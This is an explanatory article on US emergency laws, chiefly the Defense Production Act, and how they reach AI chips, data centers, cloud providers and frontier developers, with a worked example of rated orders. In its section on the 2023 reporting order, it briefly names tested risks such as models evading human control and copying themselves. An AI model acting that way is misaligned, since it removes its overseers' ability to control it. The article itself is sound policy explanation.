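# Statutory emergency powers over computing infrastructure and AI companies in the United States

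## How emergency laws reach chips, data centers and AI developers

A statutory emergency power is one that Congress has given the executive by law for use in war, crisis or national defense. The United States has well over a hundred of them, covering matters such as troop call-ups, shipping, factory output and radio. Congress wrote the ones that matter most for artificial intelligence (AI) between 1934 and 1977, decades before anyone trained a large AI model. They reach the AI industry because it depends on manufactured goods, electricity, communications and cross-border payments, which these laws already cover. The companies exposed to them include chipmakers, data center owners, cloud providers that rent out computing capacity, and frontier developers, which train the most capable models.

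The usual argument for emergency powers is that they let the president act quickly. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that campaigns for tighter limits on these powers, says they are meant to temporarily boost executive power in crises that move too fast for Congress. Congress decides in advance what the president may do, and the president decides when to use the powers.

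### Why the president needs a statute

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case against the view that the president holds these powers even without a statute, as head of the executive branch and commander in chief. Late in 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and their workers' union disagreed over a new contract. Federal mediators and then a federal wage board failed to settle the dispute, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was to start, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

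The Court ruled against Truman on June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure. Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site, gives the vote as six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." The government did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure. Two laws allowed the president to take private property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it dismissed the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, as too cumbersome for the crisis. Black found no authority for the seizure in the Constitution either. He concluded that the president's command of the armed forces did not extend to seizing private property to stop a labor dispute from halting production. He added that Congress could have authorized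 the seizure.

Truman's order to seize the steel mills opened by citing the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950 over the Korean War. The emergency did not make the seizure lawful, because declaring one gives a president no added powers unless a statute attaches powers to it.

Black's opinion offers something close to a yes-or-no test. Later courts have made more use of the separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which treats presidential power as a matter of degree. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the "gold standard" for analyzing executive power. The center exists to promote Jackson's legacy, but few lawyers would quarrel with the description. Jackson sorted presidential action into three categories:

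1. **With Congress's authorization, express or implied.** The president's authority is at its maximum, because he has his own powers plus everything that Congress can delegate.
2. **In Congress's silence.** The president can rely only on his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority. Congress's inaction may in practice invite him to act, and Jackson expected events to decide such cases more than legal theory.
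3. **Against Congress's expressed or implied will.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb." He keeps his own constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject.

The government conceded that Congress had not authorized the steel seizure. Truman also could not argue that Congress had been silent. Its laws allowed the government to seize plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders and to condemn property (force its sale or temporary use, with compensation), and they set out a separate procedure for strikes that threatened the wider economy. In 1947 Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures in labor disputes. Jackson therefore applied the rule for presidential action against Congress's will and found the order invalid.

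The justices who ruled against Truman did not all agree on the limits of presidential power. Justice Tom Clark voted against him only because Truman had ignored procedures set by Congress. Clark thought that without such procedures, the president's power to act would depend on how grave the situation was. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or attack. Three justices would have upheld the seizure. *Youngstown* thus leaves some room for a president to act without a statute in a sudden catastrophe, and a government lawyer defending an improvised order to shut down a dangerous AI system would surely rely on that. The president has less room where Congress has already legislated, as it has extensively on industrial production, electricity and communications.

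Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions," and that the burden of persuasion would rest heavily on anyone attacking it. So once the government can cite a statute, the argument shifts to whether the statute's words cover the order. An AI company that would easily defeat a presidential order issued without statutory authority may well lose if the government can cite a statute for the same order.

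### Where a government can press on AI

Emergency orders can affect any of the inputs a frontier model depends on, including chips. A few firms design and make the specialized processors that AI needs, so a government that decides which customers those firms supply first also decides who can train a large model this year. In November 2026, the Hindustan Times article *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law* relayed a Washington Post report that defense officials had considered using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to pressure Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips. One person told the Post that the law could force the company to shift more production to military projects. The Pentagon denied that the conversations took place.

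Data centers, the buildings that house the chips, are an easier target in one respect because they cannot move. An order could reserve part of a site's capacity for the government or close the site altogether. The government could also act through the electricity supply, since the chips cannot run without power. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported on an October 2026 order that authorized a power distributor to direct "large-load customers," a group that can include data centers, to back-up supplies if needed. If the government took control of the cables and exchanges that connect a data center to its users, the chips could keep running but be of no use to anyone elsewhere.

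Many AI developers own few chips and rent computing capacity from cloud providers instead. A provider can suspend a customer in minutes, including one abroad whom American officials could not reach directly, so an order to the provider has the same effect as an order to the customer.

The remaining points of control are the developer's model weights, staff and services. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. An order might require a developer to hand over the weights, keep them from a foreign buyer or delete them. But files are easy to copy, and an order to the developer does nothing about a copy that has already leaked. The government can also demand information or work from the developer, or access to the model. In a mild example, the Biden administration used the DPA to have developers report the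 results of safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

The old laws fit some of these points better than others. Chips are industrial goods, so a law written to direct supplies of steel or aluminum covers them easily. Model weights and researchers' labor fit less well, and the wording of each statute matters most for them.

### Standing powers and dormant powers

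Emergency laws differ in what the government must do before using them. *National Emergency Powers* (2021), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, distinguishes powers that are always available from powers that stay dormant until the president formally declares a national emergency. A few powers over communications have their own triggers, mostly tied to war. The four laws that bear most directly on AI divide as follows.

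| Law | What must happen first |
|---|---|
| Most of the Defense Production Act | No declaration. The president, or an agency acting for him, generally has to judge that the step serves the national defense. |
| Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | No declaration by the president. The Energy Department determines that an emergency exists in the electricity supply. |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. |
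| Parts of Section 706 of the Communications Act | The country is at war, or the president proclaims a war or the threat of one. For some parts, another proclaimed national emergency is enough. |

"Standing" here means only that no declaration is needed. Standing powers can still expire, and most of the DPA has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless Congress extends it.

Federal law uses the word "emergency" for several different things. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Never-Ending Emergencies* (2023), the record of a hearing on emergency laws, lists public health emergencies and natural disasters among the kinds that have their own statutes and procedures. An Energy Department finding under section 202(c) is also separate. To use IEEPA, the president must formally declare a national emergency, and none of these other findings is enough by itself.

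A standing power is easier to use because no one has to declare a crisis first. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that the DPA has turned from a law for wartime mobilization into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention, which presidents of both parties have used under an increasingly broad idea of national defense. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such intervention on principle, but one would expect a power that requires no declaration to expand in this way.

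In the U.S. Supreme Court case, Jackson wrote favorably of dormant emergency powers that Congress grants by statute, because the public can know their extent and limits and the people affected can read their rights and duties in the law. But he thought emergency powers were compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive who uses them controls them.

### Declaring a national emergency, step by step

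For a quarter century after *Youngstown*, Congress did little to meet that condition. The Korean War emergency that Truman had cited in his steel order was still in force during the Vietnam War. According to the Congressional Research Service, four proclamations were in effect by 1973, the oldest dating from the bank closures of 1933, and each had activated all the dormant emergency powers. A special Senate committee counted 470 emergency provisions in federal law and found no process by which the old proclamations would lapse. In response, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act (NEA), which President Gerald Ford signed in September 1976. The act made the powers activated by the old proclamations dormant again and set the procedure that presidents have followed since.

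The president declares a national emergency by proclamation or executive order, and must immediately send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The National Emergencies Act (50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651) does not define an emergency, so the president decides what qualifies unless a court or Congress intervenes. Nobody else's declaration has the same effect. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* reports a December 2026 Senate speech in which Sanders, an independent senator, called AI a "national emergency" and demanded immediate action, but the speech activated no legal powers.

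**Naming the statutes.** The president may not use any emergency power "unless and until" he specifies the provisions of law under which he or his officials will act. This was the sharpest break with the old practice, under which one proclamation activated every emergency power. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* reprints the declaration that President George W. Bush issued on September 14, 2001, after that week's terrorist attacks. Bush named nine sections of the laws on the armed forces and the Coast Guard but did not name IEEPA, so the declaration gave him no power over foreign transactions. A president may name more statutes in later executive orders without declaring a new emergency, so a company that wants to know its exposure has to follow those orders as well as the original declaration.

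During an emergency, the president must keep a file of his significant orders, and each agency must keep a file of its rules. Congress must receive both promptly, and in confidence "where appropriate." Within 90 days after each six-month period of the emergency, the president must also report to Congress what the government has spent using the emergency powers, with a final report after the emergency ends. Compliance has been poor, or at least hard to trace. At a May 2023 hearing of a House Transportation and Infrastructure subcommittee, its chairman, Scott Perry, said it was unclear who had received the reports or whether anyone had produced them. Six weeks later, President Joe Biden authorized three department heads to submit some of them, in a memorandum reprinted in the U.S. Code.

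Even a report filed on time would reveal little about an emergency aimed at computing, because it covers only federal spending. An order to a cloud company to cut off its foreign customers might cost the company billions of dollars and the Treasury almost nothing.

Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. The House added this rule on the floor in 1975, evidently to make expiry the normal outcome. In practice, renewal takes very little effort. In September 2024, Biden continued the September 2001 emergency for another year with a notice of a few sentences, which gave the continuing terrorist threat as the reason. The Act does not limit the number of renewals.

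Congress can also vote to end an emergency by a joint resolution, which the president may veto. When either Congress or the president ends an emergency, the powers stop, but pending proceedings continue and a company still owes any penalty it incurred during the emergency.

The procedures in the National Emergencies Act do not apply to the standing powers in the Defense Production Act and section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. An official can issue an order under either law without a declared national emergency or the yearly notice needed to continue one. The only statutory limits on the order are the conditions, reporting requirements and time limits in the law that authorizes it.

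## Priority and allocation orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act is the standing power that comes closest to a direct claim on computing capacity. It lets the government require a company to fill government orders ahead of others and, when supplies run short, decide how a whole industry distributes what it makes. The government still pays for what it orders, but the company loses some freedom to choose whom it serves and when.

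### What section 101 authorizes

The main provision of Title I is section 101, whose first sentence grants three powers. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, reprints that sentence in full.

The president may require a company to put work under a contract he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of its other work. Used alone, this power changes the schedules of companies that have already agreed to supply the government.

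The President may also require a company to accept the contract. To secure the priority, he can "require acceptance and performance of such contracts" by "any person he finds to be capable of their performance." "Person" includes corporations, so this power applies even to companies that have never sold to the government and do not want to.

Finally, the section lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them, how much they get and on what terms, as far as he judges that the national defense requires it. He can do this without a government contract. An allocation order can set how much a company sells to other private companies, or prohibit certain uses of the company's own plant.

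Congress excluded employment contracts from the ranking and acceptance powers. The president cannot use Title I to control wages or prices unless Congress authorizes it by joint resolution. Private persons do not have to help develop chemical or biological weapons unless the president or a cabinet secretary directly authorizes the demand.

Section 101(b) adds a condition for the most intrusive use of these powers, which is controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first make two findings:

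1. The material is a "scarce and critical material essential to the national defense."
2. The national defense cannot get what it needs of the material by other means without a significant dislocation of normal civilian distribution, serious enough to create "appreciable hardship."

The second finding is that the government could not buy what it needs, or have its orders filled first, without causing serious shortages for other buyers. With both findings, the president may control how the whole supply is distributed.

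A president can make both findings required by section 101(b) with little documentation. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), issued on July 30, made them for scrap and waste containing critical minerals. It is about a page long and cites American reliance on imports, but gives no figures for supply or demand. Congress does not have to approve the findings, so a company that doubts them has to persuade a court, and judges tend to defer to presidents on what the national defense needs.

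### Whether the act covers chips, cloud capacity and models

The powers in Title I depend on the definition of "national defense." In 1950 the term meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. Congress has since widened it to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign nations' militaries and critical infrastructure, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure at home. Computing capacity for planning military supply routes would clearly qualify, and capacity for finding flaws in the software that runs the electricity grid very probably would too. An order meant only to help an American developer overtake a foreign rival would be harder to justify, though government lawyers could cite the phrase "any directly related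 activity" at the end of the definition's main list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the priorities system for most industrial goods. Its *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) defines the things an order can cover. "Materials" includes components, products and supplies of all kinds, along with technical information or services "ancillary to the use" of them. "Services" means any effort needed for, or incidental to, the development, production, delivery or use of an industrial resource. "Facilities" means nearly all buildings other than farms, churches and private homes, and includes services relating to their use.

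Chips are clearly covered, and the Bureau of Industry and Security uses semiconductors in its example of how a priority passes to a supplier. Cloud capacity is covered nearly as clearly, because a cloud provider rents out the use of equipment inside a building, which looks like a service, a facility or both. The label could matter because Section 101(b) requires its two findings only for controlling a "material." The government might therefore classify cloud capacity as a service to avoid making them. A cloud company could respond that its service is ancillary to the use of chips, which would make it a material under the bureau's definition.

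Access to a model also looks like a service if the developer already sells it to paying customers. Model weights are harder to classify. They could count as a product or as technical information, but the definition covers technical information only when it is ancillary to the use of something else, and the weights are usually the main thing of value. The exclusion for employment contracts prevents the government from ordering individual researchers to work for it, but would not obviously stop it from placing a priority contract for engineering work with their employer.

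Some advocates want the government to use the act for computing. *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, Joel Dodge's 2024 paper in the same Vanderbilt University series as Tirumala (2026), proposed that the executive branch use the act to acquire semiconductors and other hardware for a public cloud. A public cloud would not by itself meet the act's definition of national defense, so the government would first have to tie it to a qualifying program.

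### Who may issue a rated order

A rated order is a government-backed order that a company must accept and fill before its other customers' orders. The president rarely signs one. President Barack Obama's 2012 Executive Order 13603 divides the work of issuing them among cabinet departments in two steps.

A program can receive priority support only if it is an "approved program," meaning that one of three departments has determined in writing that it promotes the national defense. The secretary of defense makes that determination for military production and space, the secretary of energy for energy production and use, and the secretary of homeland security for everything else.

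The department with authority over the goods then applies the powers. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee, lists six departments: Agriculture for food, Energy for all forms of energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transportation, Defense for water, and Commerce for all other materials, services and facilities. Commerce therefore has authority over chips, servers and cloud services, and Energy has authority over the electricity that runs them, so one data center could receive orders from both departments under different rules.

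The Commerce Department's rules are the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 C.F.R. part 700). Its Bureau of Industry and Security has let five agencies rate their own contracts: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. An official at one of these agencies can therefore rate a cloud contract for an approved program without asking the White House.

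Neenan and Nicastro report that the Defense Department includes a rating in virtually all eligible contracts for items under Commerce's authority. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order approved in August, is meant in part to get rating authority efficiently to the contractors that operate the department's sites. These sites include national laboratories, which buy some of the largest supercomputers in the country.

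### Accepting, refusing and passing on an order

Every rated order carries one of two rating symbols, DO or DX. According to *Priorities and Allocations* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, all DO orders rank equally and take preference over unrated orders. All DX orders rank equally and take preference over both DO and unrated orders. Only a few programs may use DX. A short code after the symbol identifies the program, so "DO-A7" means an ordinary-priority order for defense electronics and communications equipment. The order must also include a delivery date, an authorized signature or its digital equivalent, and a statement that the priorities regulation applies.

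Section 700.13 of the regulation, reprinted in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, requires a supplier to accept every rated order and fill it regardless of what it has already promised to others, unless an exception applies. The supplier may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order or impose different terms. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it also does not have to offer the government a discount or better terms.

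A supplier must refuse a rated order if it cannot deliver by the stated date. Conflicts with unrated or lower-rated orders are not grounds for refusal, because the supplier is supposed to delay those orders. It must also refuse a DO order that would interfere with a DO or DX order it accepted earlier, and a DX order that would interfere with an earlier DX order. In each case, it must offer the earliest delivery date it can manage.

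In other cases the supplier may refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for a product it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also refuse to supply something it makes or acquires only for its own use, provided it has sold none in the previous two years. A frontier developer that trains models in its own data center and has never rented out space there would have a good argument under that exception, while a company that rents out half its chips and trains on the rest would have a much weaker one. The Pentagon's threats against the AI developer Anthropic raise the separate question of whether the government can make a company change its product or its terms.

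Neenan and Nicastro note that the department carrying out the order can override these rights of refusal, because the regulation grants them only "unless otherwise directed" by the department. The statute itself requires only that the president find the company capable of doing the work.

The supplier must answer in writing or electronically. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives it 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and a refusal must include reasons. Emergency preparedness orders can set a shorter limit. If the supplier accepts but later expects to be late, it must immediately tell the customer why and give a new date. If it gives this notice orally, it must confirm it in writing within one working day.

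A supplier that needs parts to fill a rated order must order them under the same rating. *Extension of priority ratings*, section 700.15 in the eCFR, requires each of these orders to include all the elements of a rated order. In the bureau's example, a company filling a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must use that rating to buy the semiconductors, and the semiconductor company must use it with its own suppliers. This requirement, which lawyers call flow-down, lets one government contract reach companies that have never dealt with the government. A buyer can leave the rating off orders under $125,000, the price of a few high-end chips.

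### A worked example: 10,000 accelerators

In this example with invented numbers, a cloud company owns 10,000 accelerators, the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. It has rented 9,000 of them to private customers under ordinary contracts and has 1,000 spare.

The Defense Department places a DO order for the use of 3,000 accelerators, starting next month. The company has 1,000 to spare and needs 2,000 more. It can't refuse the order because of its contracts with private customers, which are unrated, so it accepts and takes the 2,000 from those customers. The rules rank unrated customers below rated ones but not against one another, so the company has considerable freedom to decide which of them lose capacity.

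A few weeks later, the company receives a DX order for 8,000 accelerators. It first takes the 7,000 still allotted to private customers. It then takes 1,000 from the DO customer, because a DX order outranks a DO order.

| Stage | Spare | Private customers | DO customer | DX customer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any rated order | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| After the DO order for 3,000 | 0 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
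| After the DX order for 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

If the order for 8,000 were also rated DO, the company could divert the 7,000 accelerators meant for private customers but not the 3,000 committed to the earlier DO customer. It would have to refuse the requested date for the full order and offer the earliest date on which it could supply all 8,000.

A rated order displaces other work only as far as its delivery date requires. If the DX customer could wait until some private contracts ended, the company could schedule the work around them and would not have to cut off anyone early. Agencies can also upgrade an existing order from unrated to DO, or from DO to DX. Under the eCFR's *Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders*, the upgrade takes effect on the day the supplier receives it. A private customer could therefore lose its capacity to a government customer whose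 contract ranked no higher than its own the day before.

The company still owes the DO customer 1,000 accelerators, so it orders them from its chipmaker. If it may use the DO rating for the purchase, the chipmaker must give the order priority over unrated ones, including those from rival cloud companies and frontier developers. The chipmaker then places DO-rated orders for memory and other parts. If the chipmaker fills the order from stock instead, it has 90 days to place rated orders to replace what it used.

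The cloud company's rating might not automatically cover new accelerators. A rating normally flows down to parts that go into the finished product, but the company sells a service, and the accelerators would stay in its data center. Commerce might therefore treat them as production equipment or as part of a plant expansion, either of which requires specific rating authority. The company could not assume it had that authority, though the government would probably grant it for a program it cared about.

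The other limit is that a rating under American regulations cannot by itself compel a factory abroad, and much of the world's advanced chip production takes place in Taiwan. The Defense Department has security-of-supply arrangements with some countries, under which each side can ask the other for help with its own orders. The nine countries the bureau added to its list in 2024 include Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan. An American chip designer must therefore give the rated customer the first chips it receives, but it may have no legal means of getting more made.

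The cloud company cannot use the government's rating to replace the 9,000 accelerators its private customers lost, because those chips are not needed to fill a rated order. Its order for replacements comes after all rated orders. A rating moves shortages from the government to other buyers without adding any chips. To add capacity, the government would have to use other tools, such as the loans and purchase commitments in Title III of the act.

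### Allocation orders

An allocation order controls how a material, service or facility is distributed, not just which contracts are filled first. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* restricts these orders to cases where priority ratings cannot meet national defense needs, or could meet them only with severe and prolonged disruption to the ordinary economy. The Commerce Department may not use them to ration goods at the retail level. It must spread the burden equitably among suppliers and may not require any supplier to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

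Before issuing an allocation order, Commerce must write a plan that identifies what it will allocate and which sources the order will cover, gives the percentages or quantities and the start and end dates, and evaluates the effect on civilian customers. If the order would control the general civilian distribution of a material, the commerce secretary must also make the two section 101(b) findings in writing, and the president must approve them.

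Allocation orders come in three forms, and each has a plausible use in computing:

- A **set-aside** makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. Commerce could tell each large cloud company to keep a tenth of its accelerators available.
- A **directive** tells a company to do something or to stop doing it. It can reduce production of an item, prohibit a particular use of a facility, or divert a facility from one purpose to another. Commerce could have a data center switch from training commercial models to military simulations.
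- An **allotment** fixes the maximum quantity that may go to a specific use. Commerce could cap the number of new accelerators available for a particular defense program.

A company must comply with an order as far as it can and report at once if it cannot comply fully. It may not raise its prices or change its terms because of the order. Commerce can send an order to a named company or publish one in the Federal Register for a whole class of companies.

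Neenan and Nicastro wrote in 2023 that no president had taken an allocation action under Title I since the end of the Cold War. They mentioned a surviving arrangement, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from 1951. Airlines that join it make aircraft available for military use in a crisis and receive preference for the Defense Department's peacetime business. A government that wanted computing capacity on call could offer cloud companies a similar bargain and might never need to compel them to provide it.

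The long disuse ended in August 2026 at the latest, when Commerce issued a directive for black mass (the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries) and tungsten waste. American sellers must allocate 100 percent of their monthly sales of these materials to buyers located in the United States unless the Bureau of Industry and Security grants an exception, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The bureau said it intended to answer requests for exceptions within 14 days. The order took effect on August 27 and runs for a year, but the bureau may extend it, according to Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. The bureau issued the rule as final while inviting comments, so companies could not object before it was issued.

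In practice this is an export ban issued under a domestic supply law. The same method could require chipmakers to sell all their accelerators, or a fixed share, to American buyers. The president would first have to find that accelerators were scarce and critical, which would not be difficult in a year of shortages. The government already restricts exports of advanced chips under separate law, but those controls do not determine which American companies get the chips, so it might gain more from using the directive domestically.

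A directive would be less suited to halting a training run that officials considered dangerous. The regulation allows allocation when supply falls short of defense needs, and a dangerous training run is not a shortage. The government could cite the broad wording of section 101(a), the protection of critical infrastructure, and its power to rewrite its own regulation. The developer would answer that Congress wrote Title I to get things made and delivered. It could also ask a court to require clearer words from Congress before reading the section to let the government stop research.

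### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Willful violation of Title I or its regulations is a crime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* also lets the government seek an injunction, a court order to comply. An older edition of the same section gives the maximum punishment under the DPA as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The bureau removed these figures from the regulation in 2024 and now refers readers to the act. If Commerce thinks a failure to comply was inadvertent, it may first write to the company and tell it what to correct. Commerce can treat failure to make the correction as willful.

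A $10,000 fine is negligible for a large cloud or chip company, but the executives who would have to approve a refusal could face prison. An injunction is a more serious threat to the company than the fine, because contempt penalties for defying a court order are not capped at $10,000.

A company that obeys a rated order may have to break its contracts with other customers. Section 707 of the act shields it from liability for doing so. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection against claims* repeats the rule in section 700.90, which says that a person is not liable for damages or penalties for an act or failure to act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance." The protection applies even if a court later declares the order invalid. In the illustrative case, the private customers who lost their accelerators could not recover damages for capacity that the rated orders required.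 A careful general counsel might otherwise advise a company to resist every doubtful order. The rule usually makes compliance safer, so courts hear fewer challenges from the companies best placed to bring them.

Section 707 protects a company only from liability that results from complying with an order. If the cloud company had taken 4,000 accelerators from private customers when the DO order required 2,000, it would struggle to use section 707 as a defense for the other 2,000. Neenan and Nicastro add that the section gives a contractor no blanket immunity from claims by people its product injures, and no automatic right to reimbursement from the government. They cite *Hercules v. United States* (1996), in which the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange for the cost of settling veterans' claims. A developer that supplied a model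 under a rated order could therefore still be sued if the model caused serious harm.

### Ventilators, vaccines and a pipeline

The most prominent recent use of Title I outside the military came during the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used it for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, according to Levin. The contract shows how broadly "capable of their performance" can be read, since the company was known for cars. It is weaker evidence that the government can force an unwilling company into a new line of business. General Motors had started working with a ventilator maker, Ventec, before President Donald Trump ordered the use of the act, and it did not test in court whether it could have refused an order for something it did not normally supply.

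The Trump and Biden administrations also placed ratings on vaccine-related contracts. Flow-down mattered more than compelled acceptance for these contracts, because vaccine makers wanted the government's business but had to compete for ingredients, equipment and packaging. A rating put them ahead of other drug companies that needed the same supplies. Neenan and Nicastro cite a Government Accountability Office count of at least 73 uses of Title I for the pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021. The market for AI chips is similar to the one for vaccine supplies, with many buyers competing for the output of a few specialized suppliers.

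Disasters have led to even more orders. After the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months, for work such as building housing and restoring electrical systems. The government used the same title in 2001 to secure natural gas for utilities facing blackouts and in 2022 to relieve a shortage of infant formula. Most of these orders were for work the companies already did, which helps explain why so few led to public disputes.

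In March 2026 the Energy Department ordered the restart of oil production at the Sable Offshore pipeline in California. The Congressional Record index lists the order as the subject of House remarks on March 17. The government had sought only goods through the ventilator and vaccine contracts, but this order also served to override state regulators who were blocking the oil operation, as Joel Dodge and Todd Tucker describe in the Vanderbilt series.

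Section 101(c) lets the president issue orders to maximize domestic energy supplies only if he finds that the materials, services or facilities are scarce, critical and essential to that purpose, and that he cannot reasonably achieve it without using this power. Neither section 101(c) nor section 101(a) mentions state permits. A state challenging such an order could argue that the power to rank contracts and allocate goods does not include a power to cancel environmental and safety rules. The federal government could reply that a valid federal order overrides conflicting state law, and the operator could cite section 707 as a defense against state penalties for complying with the order. The same arguments would arise if a department ordered a data center to run gas turbines that a state had refused to permit.

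### What Title I cannot do

The original 1950 act gave the government much broader powers than the present one. Title II let it requisition property, or take it for public use and pay for it. In the steel case, Truman's lawyers dismissed the Title II procedure as too cumbersome. Other titles let the government cap prices and wages, control credit and settle labor disputes. Congress let all these titles lapse in 1953 and repealed them in 2009.

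Title I lets the government act as a customer with a right to be served first, or as a regulator that directs how owners use their property. It does not let the government take ownership of a company's chips or model weights, or seize a data center and run it with federal managers, as Truman tried to do with the steel mills. Seizure would require another statute, and a few laws allow the seizure of plants under specific conditions.

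A broad allocation order would be hard to distinguish from a requisition. If a directive diverted all of a data center's capacity to federal work for a year, the company would still own the building and the chips but would have no say in their use. It could argue that the government had effectively used the requisition power that Congress had let expire. It could also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

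## The 2023 order that AI developers report large training runs

For AI developers, the Biden administration used a different part of the Defense Production Act. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president demand information from companies even when the government is not buying anything from them. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which directed the commerce secretary to use the act to make developers report on their largest models. Owners of large computing clusters would also have to report what they had and where.

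Executive orders instruct officials, so no company had to report until the Commerce Department asked it to. The department first asked in January 2024, and that September it proposed a rule permanently requiring quarterly reports. It had not finalized the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from "any person," require reports and records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. He may do this as far as he considers necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of how well American industry can meet national defense needs.

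Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security normally uses section 705 to survey industrial sectors about employment, finances, production and supply chains, often because the military wants to know where American manufacturing is weakening. Section 705 also allows the government to inspect premises, which could include data centers. The government might argue that model weights are "information" it can demand, but it would have difficulty explaining why it needed a working copy of a company's main product to study the industry.

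Congress attached several limits:

- **Purpose.** Officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, and must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate and authoritative data.
- **Confidentiality.** The government may not disclose information that the president considers confidential, or that the company asks it to protect, unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense.
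- **Penalties.** A company that willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, and individuals also risk up to a year in prison. The same maximums apply to anyone who willfully discloses protected information. If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt.

Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would raise both maximum fines to $100,000.

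Section 705 is also subject to the act's sunset clause, since it is not among the few exempt provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). But the section's own text lets the president use it while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." If the act lapsed, the government could argue that Congress meant the information-gathering power to outlast the rest. A company could answer that the two-year extension had lapsed along with the section that grants it.

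### What developers and data center owners had to report

The order covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." It defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), that could do many kinds of work and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

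These companies had to tell the government about current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

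Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report it, so the duty could apply to a cloud provider that did not train AI models itself. A separate part of the order dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies and relied on a declared national emergency over cyberattacks, as Biden told Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*.

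### The thresholds, in chips and days

Developers cannot easily tell before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order set numerical thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The department's proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), kept some of these thresholds and changed others.

| What is measured | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
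| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second |
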